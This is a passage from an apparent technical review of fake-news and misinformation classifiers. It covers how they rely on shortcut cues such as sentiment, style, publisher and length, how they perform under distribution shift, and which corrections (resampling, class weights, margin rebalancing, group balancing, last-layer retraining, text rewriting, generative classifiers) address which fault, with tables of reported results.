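One experiment used the existing texts unchanged. Separate programs sorted them by four cues: sentiment (positive or negative), style (subjective or neutral), topic (two groups of four topics), and perplexity, which measures how hard the wording is for a language model to predict. Wan and colleagues then chose the training texts so that, for example, the false ones were negative and the true ones positive, and reversed the pairing in the test set. As a control, they trained the same detector on the same number of randomly chosen texts. The table gives the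 average accuracy of a detector built on DeBERTa across all 16 datasets, or 15 for sentiment.

| Cue | Random training texts | Cue reversed between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81% | 57% |
| Style | 82% | 73% |
| Topic | 82% | 73% |
| Perplexity | 81% | 54% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. On Pheme, a collection of tweets about breaking news, reversing the sentiment lowered accuracy from 90% to 31%, while on one dataset from Kaggle accuracy stayed at 100%, and in a few cases it rose. Individual results are not very reliable, because some of the test sets seem to contain only about 20 texts and some may consist mostly of one label. On one of the new datasets, the control reached 96% or more in two settings, although detectors normally do little better than chance on that dataset.

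The other experiment planted cues by having the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rewrite every text in contrasting versions, such as formal and informal, with instructions to keep the content the same. In training, the false texts appeared in one version and the true texts in the other, and the test set swapped the versions. BERT and DeBERTa were frozen, with a small neural network trained on top, while the two language models were only prompted, without training on the datasets.

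| Cue added by rewriting | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting, such as paraphrase | 17.3% | 11.2% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Imagined age of the author | 73.4% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 53.8% |
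| Imagined gender of the author | 74.3% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 53.6% |

A classifier that used only the cue would score 0% here, and one that ignored it would stay near 80%. The actual scores were 6% to 9%, so the cue must have decided almost every prediction. Accuracy changed only slightly when Wan and colleagues split the rewritten texts at random, so the rewriting had not destroyed the other evidence. Age and gender had little effect because the versions differed so little that human annotators could not tell them apart.

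Three further detectors, all designed to resist bias, scored between 7% and 23% on the first four planted cues. Rewriting the texts again to remove the cues helped more but did not restore the original accuracy.

DeBERTa also learned to recognise sentiment. Training it on the texts with planted sentiment, labelled only "real" or "fake", raised its accuracy on ordinary sentiment datasets by up to 26.7%. The detectors became more confident as their predictions got worse, so a moderator could not have used low confidence to spot likely errors.

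These numbers measure how much a detector relies on a cue and do not predict how much accuracy it would lose in practice. In real data, cues rarely match every label, and they fade more often than they reverse. When a cue disappears rather than reverses, a classifier that depends on it should perform near chance, as the network trained on stars and moons did.

The two prompted language models lost little accuracy. They weren't trained on the planted cues, so they had no opportunity to learn them, and they started at only 54% and 59%, so they had little accuracy to lose. This explanation is simpler than Wan and colleagues' interpretation that the models pick up on deeper meaning.

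The new datasets test factual knowledge more directly. Wan and colleagues turned quiz questions into statements and made half of them false by changing the answer, as in "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". True and false statements therefore have almost the same wording. Trained detectors scored only slightly above 50%, so little of their success on other datasets seems to come from factual knowledge.

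### New publishers, topics and years

Planted cues are artificial, and classifiers in use face more ordinary changes. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) introduces misinfo-general, a benchmark for measuring the effects of such changes. It contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, dated 2017 to 2022. The articles come from the NELA collections, and the labels come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates publishers rather than individual articles. To reduce artefacts, Verhoeven and colleagues removed duplicates and masked web addresses and publishers' mentions of their own names.

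They trained a classifier on DeBERTa-v3 with most of the encoder frozen. Their main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the predicted and the actual labels:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones, and it depends less on the class prior than F1 does.

| What is new in the test set | MCC on familiar material | MCC on new material |
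|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Year, with the same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| The COVID-19 pandemic | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topic | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publisher | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience publishers | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Other publishers rated "questionable" | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The scores are modest even on familiar material, with an F1 of 0.57 for unreliable articles in the random split. New topics and new publishers lower the MCC by about 0.1, a much smaller drop than the ISOT results would suggest. Articles about the pandemic caused no drop, although they contained many new words. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about other topics.

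Political leaning had the largest effect. A classifier trained only on left-leaning and centrist publishers had an MCC of 0.19 on right-leaning ones, and it did worse on both reliable and unreliable articles. A classifier trained on one side of politics would therefore make many more mistakes on the other, and a random test split would not reveal this.

Performance fell mostly when the training and test years were far apart. Classifiers trained on 2020, 2021 or 2022 did about equally well on each of those years, but every classifier trained on a year after 2017 had an MCC of only 0.26 to 0.34 when tested on 2017. Some of this drop may occur because the yearly collections contain different mixes of publishers.

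Another experiment helps explain why ISOT is so much worse. Verhoeven and colleagues limited the training data to the most prolific publisher in each class, which still left hundreds of thousands of articles. The gap in MCC between familiar and new publishers grew from 0.1 to about 0.5, then shrank as they added the second and third most prolific publishers. The number of publishers matters more here than the number of articles, because with many publishers, each one's style covers only part of its class.

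To test whether the classifier was simply recognising publishers, the same model was trained to name the publisher of each article. It had an MCC of 0.18 and succeeded mainly with the most prolific publishers, so recognising individual publishers cannot account for all of the classifier's performance. The experiment does not rule out that the classifier learned a style shared by many unreliable publishers, which it could do without being able to tell them apart.

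The classifier was also more accurate on publishers with more articles in the training data. Ten times as many training articles from a publisher raised the odds of a correct prediction by a factor of 1.9. After accounting for such differences, typical accuracy was 93% for reliable centrist publishers and 31% for questionable right-leaning ones.

Part of the difficulty comes from labelling whole publishers rather than single articles. Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from publishers of all kinds and judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible, 26 of which came from questionable or conspiracy publishers. An ordinary sports report on an unreliable site is also labelled "unreliable", and a classifier can predict that label only by recognising the kind of site. The benchmark thus measures how well judgements about publishers transfer, and Verhoeven and colleagues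 assume that judgements about single articles would suffer from the same changes.

### Do larger language models avoid shortcuts?

Zhou and colleagues, whose experiment with the word "honestly" showed how easily BERT learns a planted cue, also tested less obvious cues. In some reviews, the cue was any of 15 phrases that mean "honestly". In others, it was whether the reviewer wrote in a country or a city, whether the language was formal, or whether the text sounded like Shakespeare or Hemingway. For beer reviews, the task was to predict the rating for how the beer felt in the mouth, and the cue was what the reviewer said about the aroma.

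They fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on twelve such datasets and then reversed the cue. Macro-F1 fell by an average of 33 points for BERT, 11 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, 16 for Llama 2 with 13 billion and 15 for Llama 3 with 8 billion. The Llama models were more robust than BERT overall, but greater size did not guarantee improvement. When the cue was the single word "honestly" in restaurant and business reviews, reversing it lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 56 points, compared with 4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. All three Llama models lost more than 30 points on the emotions dataset when the cue was imitation of famous authors.

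This supports the simpler reading of the results in *Truth over Tricks*. A language model that is only prompted resists a planted cue, but the same kind of model can learn the cue from fine-tuning on the affected data.

There is less evidence on more recent models, and most of it concerns accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues tested two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on 28,000 articles from misinfo-general. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had an MCC of 0.46 and DeepSeek's reasoning model 0.52, compared with 0.41 for the trained DeBERTa classifier. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an older model that doesn't write out such steps, had scored 0.25 on the full collection.

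The reasoning models' written steps often refer to prior knowledge about the reliability of publishers and people quoted in the article. This knowledge is useful but would not help with an unknown source. Some of the articles may also have been in the models' training data, so Verhoeven and colleagues expect these scores to overstate how well the models would do on new material.

Labels can also make language models look worse than they are. Thibault and colleagues reviewed 100 answers from GPT-4 with web search that disagreed with the labels in LIAR-New, a later set of PolitiFact claims, and judged the explanation valid in 55 of them. One false label, for instance, referred to a fake video that the claim did not mention. Comparing F1 scores therefore favours the trained classifier in two ways, because artefacts can raise its score and ambiguous labels lower the language model's.

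*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) points out that nearly all the research on how language classifiers respond to altered inputs predates models trained to follow instructions. It also notes that in any test on a public dataset, a current model may have already seen the answers. It uses newly written examples to separate this possibility from reliance on shortcuts.

A language model can also pick up shortcuts when it first learns facts. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data about invented people whose family names were correlated with personal attributes. The models then confidently stated false attributes that fitted the name, and did so more often when the correlation was stronger. Existing methods for detecting false answers missed these errors, partly because many of those methods look for low confidence. The experiment tested recall of facts, not classification,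 but it suggests that a model may have shortcuts even before fine-tuning.

### Where the evidence covers linear classifiers

None of the large tests in this section includes a linear classifier on word counts. Thibault and colleagues used random forests, Wan and colleagues put small neural networks on top of frozen encoders, and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned whole models. The classifier in misinfo-general is the closest because, like a linear probe, it leaves most of the encoder frozen and trains little more than the top layers. Direct evidence on how word-based linear classifiers perform on new data comes from the ISOT audit, the experiment on NELA headlines from unseen publishers, and Dell'Oglio and colleagues' comparison across nine datasets.

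A linear classifier would probably be misled by some of the same cues, because simple and complex vocabulary, formal phrases and Shakespearean words such as "thine" all appear directly among its features.

For the cue based on countries and cities, Zhou and colleagues used different place names in training and testing, so the encoder could follow the cue only by recognising an unfamiliar name as a country or a city. BERT did this well enough to lose 43 points of macro-F1 on the emotions dataset when the cue reversed. The general knowledge that lets an encoder learn from few labels can also let it apply a shortcut to new words. A TF-IDF classifier ignores words absent from its training data, so it would miss most of this cue.

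Text length may be another cue that affects the two kinds of model differently. Haroon (2026, *When Benchmarks Mislead*) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, on an Urdu news dataset where fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. The model then labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake in a second Urdu dataset that has equal numbers of fake and real articles. Both classes in the second dataset average 160 to 170 words, so a rule that treats long texts as fake would give nearly the same result. Training on the second dataset and testing on the first worked much better, with a macro-F1 of 0.77.

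Linear classifiers using TF-IDF values scored about seven points lower than the encoder within the first dataset and about four points lower within the second. Normalised TF-IDF vectors retain little information about a text's length, so the linear classifiers might have relied less on length, which might partly explain their lower score on the first dataset.

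## Which corrections repair which fault

A team whose classifier labels every post true can lower the threshold for labeling a post false, weight the classes or resample the training posts. These remedies will rarely help if the classifier relies on the word "measles" or a newswire's house style. Correcting that reliance takes different training data, a limit on how much the model can learn from such cues, or rewritten texts.

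### Correcting for a changed class prior

Suppose the health team trains on 500 false and 500 true posts, then uses the classifier on a platform where 1% of posts are false. If each class keeps its wording, only the class-prior part of the log-odds changes, and Bayes' rule lets the team replace it:

$$z_{\text{use}} = z_{\text{train}} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}}{1-\pi_{\text{use}}} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}}{1-\pi_{\text{train}}}$$

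Here π is the share of false posts. Lowering π from 50% to 1% changes every score by ln(1/99) − ln(1) ≈ −4.60. If "miracle" occurs in 40% of false posts and 4% of true ones, a one-word classifier trained on equal classes gives a post with the word a 91% probability of being false, and the correction lowers this to 9%. This matches the proportion on the platform, where 10,000 posts would include 100 false ones, 40 of them with "miracle", and 9,900 true ones, 396 of them with the word, so 40/436, or 9%, of the posts with "miracle" are false. The corrected classifier flags only posts that the uncorrected one gave a probability above 99%.

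The team has to estimate the new prior. If it estimates that 1% of posts are false when 2% are, the corrected scores are about 0.7 too low. The formula also requires scores that are accurate log-odds. Support vector machines don't produce log-odds, and overfitted logistic regressions often produce inaccurate ones. If a new outbreak brings "measles" into many true posts, the wording within that class has changed, so correcting the prior isn't enough.

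A threshold can also reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a false post is as bad as 19 false alarms, the team should flag every post whose probability of being false is above 1/20, or 5%. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 5% has the same effect as adding 2.94 to the intercept. Like prior correction, this leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Class weights and resampling

Class weights multiply the loss on one class's texts by a constant. In the original collection of 50 false and 950 true posts, a weight of 19 for false posts makes the two classes count equally. For the unpenalised "miracle" classifier, this raises the intercept by 2.94, from −3.41 to −0.47, and leaves the word's weight at 2.77. Lowering the threshold to 5% gives the same result.

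Random oversampling copies minority texts until the classes are equal, which on average has the same effect as a class weight. Random undersampling instead discards majority texts, which saves computing time but makes the weights less reliable. For example, keeping only 50 of the 950 true posts leaves about two that contain "miracle". There is a 12% chance that none do, and then the word's weight grows without limit unless it is penalised.

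SMOTE, which Hasan and colleagues tried on LIAR, takes a minority text's vector x, picks one of its nearest neighbours x′ in the same class, and adds a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x'-x), \qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

With TF-IDF vectors, the new point mixes the word values of two posts and may not correspond to any readable text. It contains only words from those two posts, so it can't help the classifier recognize a new kind of false claim.

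All of these methods make the classifier's probabilities reflect the artificial class shares. A team that needs realistic probabilities has to apply the prior correction afterwards.

### Separable data: the weights stay the same

Copying texts, weighting classes and adding SMOTE points do not change a max-margin classifier. The classifier requires every training text to be at least a certain distance from the boundary, and a copy repeats a requirement that the original already meets. A SMOTE point's score lies between the scores of the two texts it came from, so it meets the requirement too. Undersampling can change the boundary, but only if it removes texts that determined it.

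Lyu and colleagues analyse a correction that does work on separable data, called margin rebalancing. It requires a margin τ times as wide for the minority class:

$$\text{maximise } \kappa \quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} w\cdot x_i+b\ \ge\ \tau\kappa & \text{minority}\\ -(w\cdot x_i+b)\ \ge\ \kappa & \text{majority}\end{cases} \qquad \lVert w\rVert\le 1$$

Their Proposition 3.1 gives the solution for any τ in terms of the ordinary max-margin classifier, for which τ = 1:

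$$w(\tau)=w(1), \qquad b(\tau)=b(1)+\frac{\tau-1}{\tau+1}\,\kappa(1)$$

To see why the weights stay the same, let D be the gap between the lowest-scoring minority example and the highest-scoring majority example for any weight vector of length 1. Both margins must fit in this gap, so τκ + κ is at most D, and the largest possible κ is D/(τ + 1). The best weight vector is therefore the one with the widest gap, whatever the value of τ, which only determines how to divide that gap between the classes.

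If the ordinary margin is 1, the gap is 2. Setting τ = 3 gives the minority class 1.5 of that gap and the majority class 0.5, which raises the intercept by 0.5. For any τ, the increase is less than the ordinary margin because the boundary has to stay inside the gap. A team that needs a larger change can move the threshold directly.

Margin rebalancing can stop a classifier from defaulting to the majority class if it ranks posts well, but it can't reduce reliance on an artefact. Suppose two posts are identical except that one contains "measles" where the other has a word with zero weight. The correction won't change the difference between their scores, apart from any small normalisation effect that was already there.

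### Penalised models and data that overlap

When the data are not separable, rebalancing can change the weights. When Lyu and colleagues included τ in the loss of a logistic regression on overlapping classes, it appeared in the equations for the weight vector's direction and length as well as the intercept.

A penalty has a similar effect even with one word. With C = 0.1, the weight of "miracle" in the health posts is 1.21. Counting each false post 19 times raises it to 2.20, because the loss grows relative to the penalty, which then shrinks the weight less. If "measles" has the same counts because of biased collection, its weight rises by the same amount. A correction for class imbalance can make a penalised classifier rely more on an artefact.

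An experiment with celebrity news shows the usual trade-off. In *Enhancing Fake News Detection on Imbalanced Data Using Resampling Techniques*, Abidin, Siswanto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on TF-IDF vectors of headlines from the GossipCop dataset. They report 5,323 fake headlines and 16,817 real ones. They resampled only the training part of each split. The table gives the results for logistic regression, with precision and recall calculated from the average error counts.

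| Resampling | Recall for fake | Precision for fake | F1 for fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 81% | 0.58 |
| Random oversampling | 72% | 62% | 0.67 |
| SMOTE | 70% | 64% | 0.67 |
| Random undersampling | 75% | 58% | 0.65 |
| Tomek links | 47% | 80% | 0.59 |
| NearMiss | 71% | 48% | 0.58 |

Tomek links are pairs of nearest neighbours with opposite labels, and Tomek-link undersampling removes the real headline from each pair. NearMiss keeps only the real headlines closest to fake ones, which probably explains its many false alarms.

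With random oversampling, the classifier detected 60% more of the fake headlines than with no resampling, but its accuracy fell from 84% to 83%. The extra detections seem to come mostly from a shifted decision boundary, because Tomek links and random oversampling gave the same average precision, 0.74, even though the classifier detected 47% of the fake headlines with Tomek links and 72% with random oversampling. Lowering the original classifier's threshold might have worked as well, as the older comparison by Sun and colleagues suggests, but Abidin and colleagues did not compare resampling with this simpler remedy.

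They state in their abstract that undersampling frequently reduced recall, but in their own counts random undersampling had the highest recall with all three types of classifier they tested. The training and test headlines came from the same collection, so the experiment can't show whether resampling affected reliance on artefacts.

### Balancing an artefact against the labels

The most direct way to weaken an artefact is to make it equally common in both classes. Suppose "measles" has the same counts as "miracle" in the health posts. The posts then fall into four groups:

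| | Contains "measles" | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| False | 20 | 30 |
| True | 38 | 912 |

Balancing only the classes leaves the word in 40% of false posts and 4% of true ones. Balancing the groups means keeping 20 posts from each. The word then occurs in half of the posts in each class, so a classifier that uses only this word gives it a weight of zero. But the team has to discard 920 of its 1,000 posts.

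Weighting the groups equally keeps all the posts, but on separable data these weights, like class weights, have no effect on the max-margin classifier. This may be why the largest networks in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues still did so badly on blond men, even with extra weight on the small groups.

Reweighting also requires someone to identify the artefact, and every group must have examples. ISOT's real articles all come from Reuters, so no weighting can balance publishers across its real and fake articles. Balancing a single word still lets the classifier use the rest of a publisher's house style. If a word carries real evidence as well as an accidental correlation, balancing removes both.

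### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting is a less compute-intensive option for classifiers with a pre-trained encoder. It fine-tunes the encoder as usual, freezes it, and replaces the final linear layer with a new one trained on group-balanced data. This can work if the encoder already represents the relevant features and only the last layer gives the artefact too much weight. A word-based classifier has no earlier layers to freeze, so the method then amounts to retraining the classifier on balanced data.

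Ravuru and Srivastava tested the method on CivilComments. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each of eight demographic identities and took the lowest of the 16 values. Retraining the last layer raised this worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Their groups came from an automatic search, but the BERT result was close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers obtained with hand-labelled groups.

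Part of such a gain can come from the intercept. Toxic comments are the minority class, and balancing the groups also balances the classes, so the new layer is more likely to predict "toxic". In a separate experiment on the same dataset, with networks trained from scratch, Li and colleagues balanced only the classes, and worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 58.1%. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore does not always mean that the classifier relies less on an artefact.

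The method failed on MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. With BERT, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and made the model no more robust, and with RoBERTa it made little difference. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new last layer can't separate out word-order patterns spread across three labels. A different method worked better there. It trains a simple model on the surface patterns alone and combines it with the main model during training, so that the main model gains little from learning the same patterns. With extra weight on rare groups, this raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words.

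### Finding the groups automatically

The groups in these experiments came from UNMASK, which edits surface patterns out of texts to test whether an encoder relies on them. A language model proposes the patterns without access to the labels and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a pattern only if its link to a label appears in two separate parts of the training data. Before editing any texts, it also checks the texts that have the pattern but not the expected label, and drops the pattern unless the classifier predicts the expected label unusually often for them. The programs for the patterns that pass every test then sort the training texts into groups for last-layer retraining or another correction.

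Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to edit 5,000 training texts and another language model to check the edits. When they reviewed 100 accepted edits themselves, 94 had kept the correct label. No one has to label groups by hand, but the procedure needs capable language models and enough texts in each group.

On CivilComments, the search found ten patterns, which together covered six of the eight identities in the dataset. A simpler search picked the ten single words with the strongest statistical link to a label. All ten were insults, and last-layer retraining with groups based on them reached only 64.8% worst-group accuracy, with large differences between runs. Adding the statistical checks to this search raised the figure to 68.2%, compared with 71.8% for UNMASK.

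Better groups do not improve every correction. When the same researchers combined the main model with a simple model of the artefacts, the result was 69.3% with the single-word groups and 66.0% with the UNMASK groups. The UNMASK version made fewer mistakes on harmless comments about each identity but missed more toxic ones, so it may have suppressed identity words too strongly.

UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can recognise. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic, style and class imbalance among the things it misses. It could find the word "measles" or a count of exclamation marks, but it would probably miss a newswire's general style or a collection built around one news event.

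### Keeping an encoder close to its starting point

Fine-tuning can change how an encoder represents a word. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. The words with vectors closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "flawed" afterwards.

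Their remedy, called NFL (short for "doN't Forget your Language"), limits this drift in one of four ways. The first freezes the encoder and trains only a linear probe. The second penalises changes in the vectors that the encoder produces for words. The third penalises changes in its parameters θ from their pre-trained values θ⁰ by adding this term to the loss:

$$\lambda\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$$

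The fourth freezes the encoder but trains a small set of extra input vectors along with the classifier. The table gives accuracy with RoBERTa on unfiltered test texts that contain at least one of the misleading words. The second dataset, Jigsaw, consists of online comments, and in its filtered training set every comment containing "people" was toxic.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Jigsaw comments |
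|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| Frozen encoder | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on word vectors | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on parameters | 91.3% | 80.9% |
| Extra input vectors | 92.9% | 78.2% |
| Last layer retrained on unfiltered data | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuned on unfiltered data | 95.6% | 82.2% |

The two best variants come close to a model trained on data without the artefact, and they need neither a list of misleading words nor any unfiltered training texts. They lose little accuracy on texts that follow the artefact. With the penalty on parameters, for example, accuracy on such reviews was 95.3%, compared with 95.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

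The strength of the penalty matters. Chew and colleagues tried values from 1 to 20,000 and used 15,000. In their comparison, robustness rose with the penalty, but a team with only biased data could not measure that rise and would have to guess how strong to make the penalty. NFL also can't remove associations that the encoder learned during pre-training, and a TF-IDF classifier has no pre-trained state to preserve.

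Even the frozen encoder performed much worse than the model trained on unfiltered data. The linear probe on top of it still learned from training reviews in which "book" was always positive.

### Rewriting the texts

Wan and colleagues, whose planted cues reduced detectors to under 10% accuracy, propose a remedy called SMF. A language model rewrites every text before it reaches the detector, both in training and in use. It can paraphrase the text, summarise it without irrelevant features, or neutralise a particular feature, such as sentiment. Only the third option requires knowing the artefact in advance.

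The table shows the BERT detector's average accuracy across 16 misinformation datasets when a planted cue pointed to the opposite label in the test set. Without planted cues or rewriting, its accuracy was 78.1%.

| Planted cue | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
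| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Imagined age of the author | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |

Paraphrasing works well against cues in word choice but poorly against sentiment, because a faithful paraphrase preserves it. Many of the scores in the table are still below 50%, so the detector still relied on what was left of the cue. Using two kinds of rewriting in turn can help more. On tweets about vaccines, the DeBERTa detector reached 45% with sentiment-neutral texts and 69% when the language model also summarised them.

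Where the planted cue was too weak to matter, as with the author's age, rewriting lowered performance by about two percentage points. A language model may blur a detail that decides whether a claim is true, or refuse to rewrite some texts. When Wan and colleagues asked Llama 3 to imitate writers of a certain age or gender, it often refused because the passage contained misinformation. If refusals stayed in the data, they would become a new cue that predicts the label.

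Rewriting could also help a word-based classifier by replacing phrases that belong to a publisher's house style. It would do less about topics and names, because a summary of a post about measles still contains "measles" and a neutral tweet about Biden still contains his name.

### When balanced data did worse

Balancing the groups removes the reward for using a shortcut, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the correct rule. For example, Chou and Hoang gave small transformers an odd-or-even task in which the largest number was the shortcut. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on all 2,048 test examples, and the table shows the share of 30 training runs in which the network at some point classified every one correctly. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that control which inputs the network combines.

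| Network | Shortcut agrees in 50% of training examples | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang suggest that a strong shortcut can help a network with enough capacity. The network quickly learns the shortcut, after which the examples that agree with it hardly affect training. The exceptions still have large losses, so they dominate the updates and can push the second layer towards the correct rule. In the two-layer, two-head networks trained with 90% agreement, the exceptions eventually influenced the updates about 17 times as strongly as the other examples. With 50% agreement, the two groups had about equal influence.

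At 50%, the shortcut predicts the label no better than chance, so the failures there show that the networks could not learn a hard rule, not that they relied on the shortcut. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that balance is always the best starting point for learning, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that balancing weakens an artefact.

The benefit also did not always last. With a stronger penalty on the weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% agreement reached perfect accuracy, but 15 of those 21 later lost it. Depth did not help on every task. On one of the three other tasks, a one-layer network succeeded in half of its runs, while no two-layer network succeeded in more than 27%. Chou and Hoang did not test reweighting or other correction methods, and all their tasks used short lists of numbers. They use "imbalance" to mean how often the shortcut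 agrees with the answer, so their results are not evidence about rare classes.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Most classifiers in this field are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns how probable a text is under each label and then applies Bayes' rule. Naive Bayes does this with word counts. A modern version trains a language model on texts that each begin with a marker for their label. To classify a new text, it tries each marker and chooses the one that makes the text most probable.

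In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues argue that this training discourages shortcuts because the model has to keep learning to predict every word of a text, even if a shortcut already predicts the label. Their generative classifiers were more robust than the alternatives on all five datasets tested, but only one, CivilComments, consists of text. On that dataset, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than an ordinary classifier (61.4% versus 53.3%) but lower overall accuracy (79.8% versus 90.6%).

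Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Generative vs Discriminative*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They first compared small networks of nearly equal size on artificial numerical data where a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the discriminative network did better on the worst-classified group. They then rewrote film reviews so that most positive ones were in youth slang and most negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training reviews followed this pattern, GPT-2 used as a generative classifier and BERT both classified about 90% of reviews correctly overall, but worst-group accuracy was near zero for GPT-2 and about 27% for BERT.

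Their results on CivilComments also favour BERT. The table gives worst-group accuracy for three model sizes trained from scratch and for standard pre-trained models.

| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38% | 43% | 42% | 45% |
| GPT-2, generative | 0% | 27% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-2, label predicted after the text | 4% | 53% | 54% | 41% |

The 0% score on the hardest demographic subgroup, which Kasa and colleagues call a complete failure, probably comes from majority-class prediction rather than a shortcut. The model's accuracy of 0.886 and weighted F1 of 0.833 match those of a rule that labels every comment "not toxic" when 88.6% of comments are not toxic.

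The threshold may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues was less accurate than a rule that never predicts "toxic", so it must have raised many false alarms, and a model that flags more comments will usually do better on toxic ones. Results also differ for the design in the table's last row, which reads the text before predicting the label. It was the best of these three designs for the medium and large models of Kasa and colleagues, but in Li and colleagues' paper it did no better than ordinary training, at 35%. Comparing the models at thresholds that flag the same share of comments would show how much of the difference comes from shortcuts. The text experiments also compare BERT with GPT-2, which differ in design and pre-training as well as in how they classify.

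Li and colleagues compared two linear classifiers: logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. When the relevant feature was very reliable, the generative method gave almost no weight to a shortcut that agreed with 90% of labels, even with 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands of examples to do the same. But when the relevant feature was four times as noisy, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both on ordinary data and on the exceptions to the shortcut. Kasa and colleagues object that the artificial data match the assumptions of discriminant analysis exactly, which gives it an advantage when the feature is reliable. Misinformation is closer to the noisy case, because the wording of a claim is at best a weak guide to whether it is true.

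## What this means for classifiers used against misinformation

Most of the test sets described so far contain between 10% and 50% false texts. A platform's moderators usually see a much smaller share, so a detector that does well on a balanced test set can be nearly useless to them.

### How common misinformation is

Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) estimates how common misinformation is on six large platforms. Fact-checkers read 500 posts per platform in each of four countries, all from October 2025. They found false or misleading claims in 25% of the posts on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

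These percentages cover posts on five topics that attract misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine, not everything on a platform. The project searched for about 100 keywords per language, half of them ambiguous or typical of false claims, and left out entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts. A post with 100 times as many views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample. The TikTok figure therefore means that a quarter of what people watch there on these topics is misleading.

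Removal counts give much lower figures. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads. But that count covers every kind of violation and leaves out violations that went undetected.

*A Semi-Supervised Framework for Misinformation Detection* (Liu, Boukouvalas and Japkowicz, 2023) gives a ratio of one unreliable tweet for every 71,428 reliable ones. The ratio is based on the 2,230 misleading tweets that Twitter removed in about a month in 2020 and a total flow of 6,000 tweets a second. Those inputs give about one in 8 million, so the published rate is roughly 100 times too high. Even the corrected rate measures how often Twitter removed tweets rather than how often tweets were false.

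Nobody knows what share of the posts in a whole stream are false. The share among the posts a detector classifies might be 25% in one setting and a small fraction of 1% in another.

### One detector at four rates

Suppose a detector catches 95% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The table shows its results on a million posts.

| Share of false posts | False posts caught | True posts flagged | Precision | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
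|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 25% | 237,500 | 37,500 | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 95% | 99.99% |

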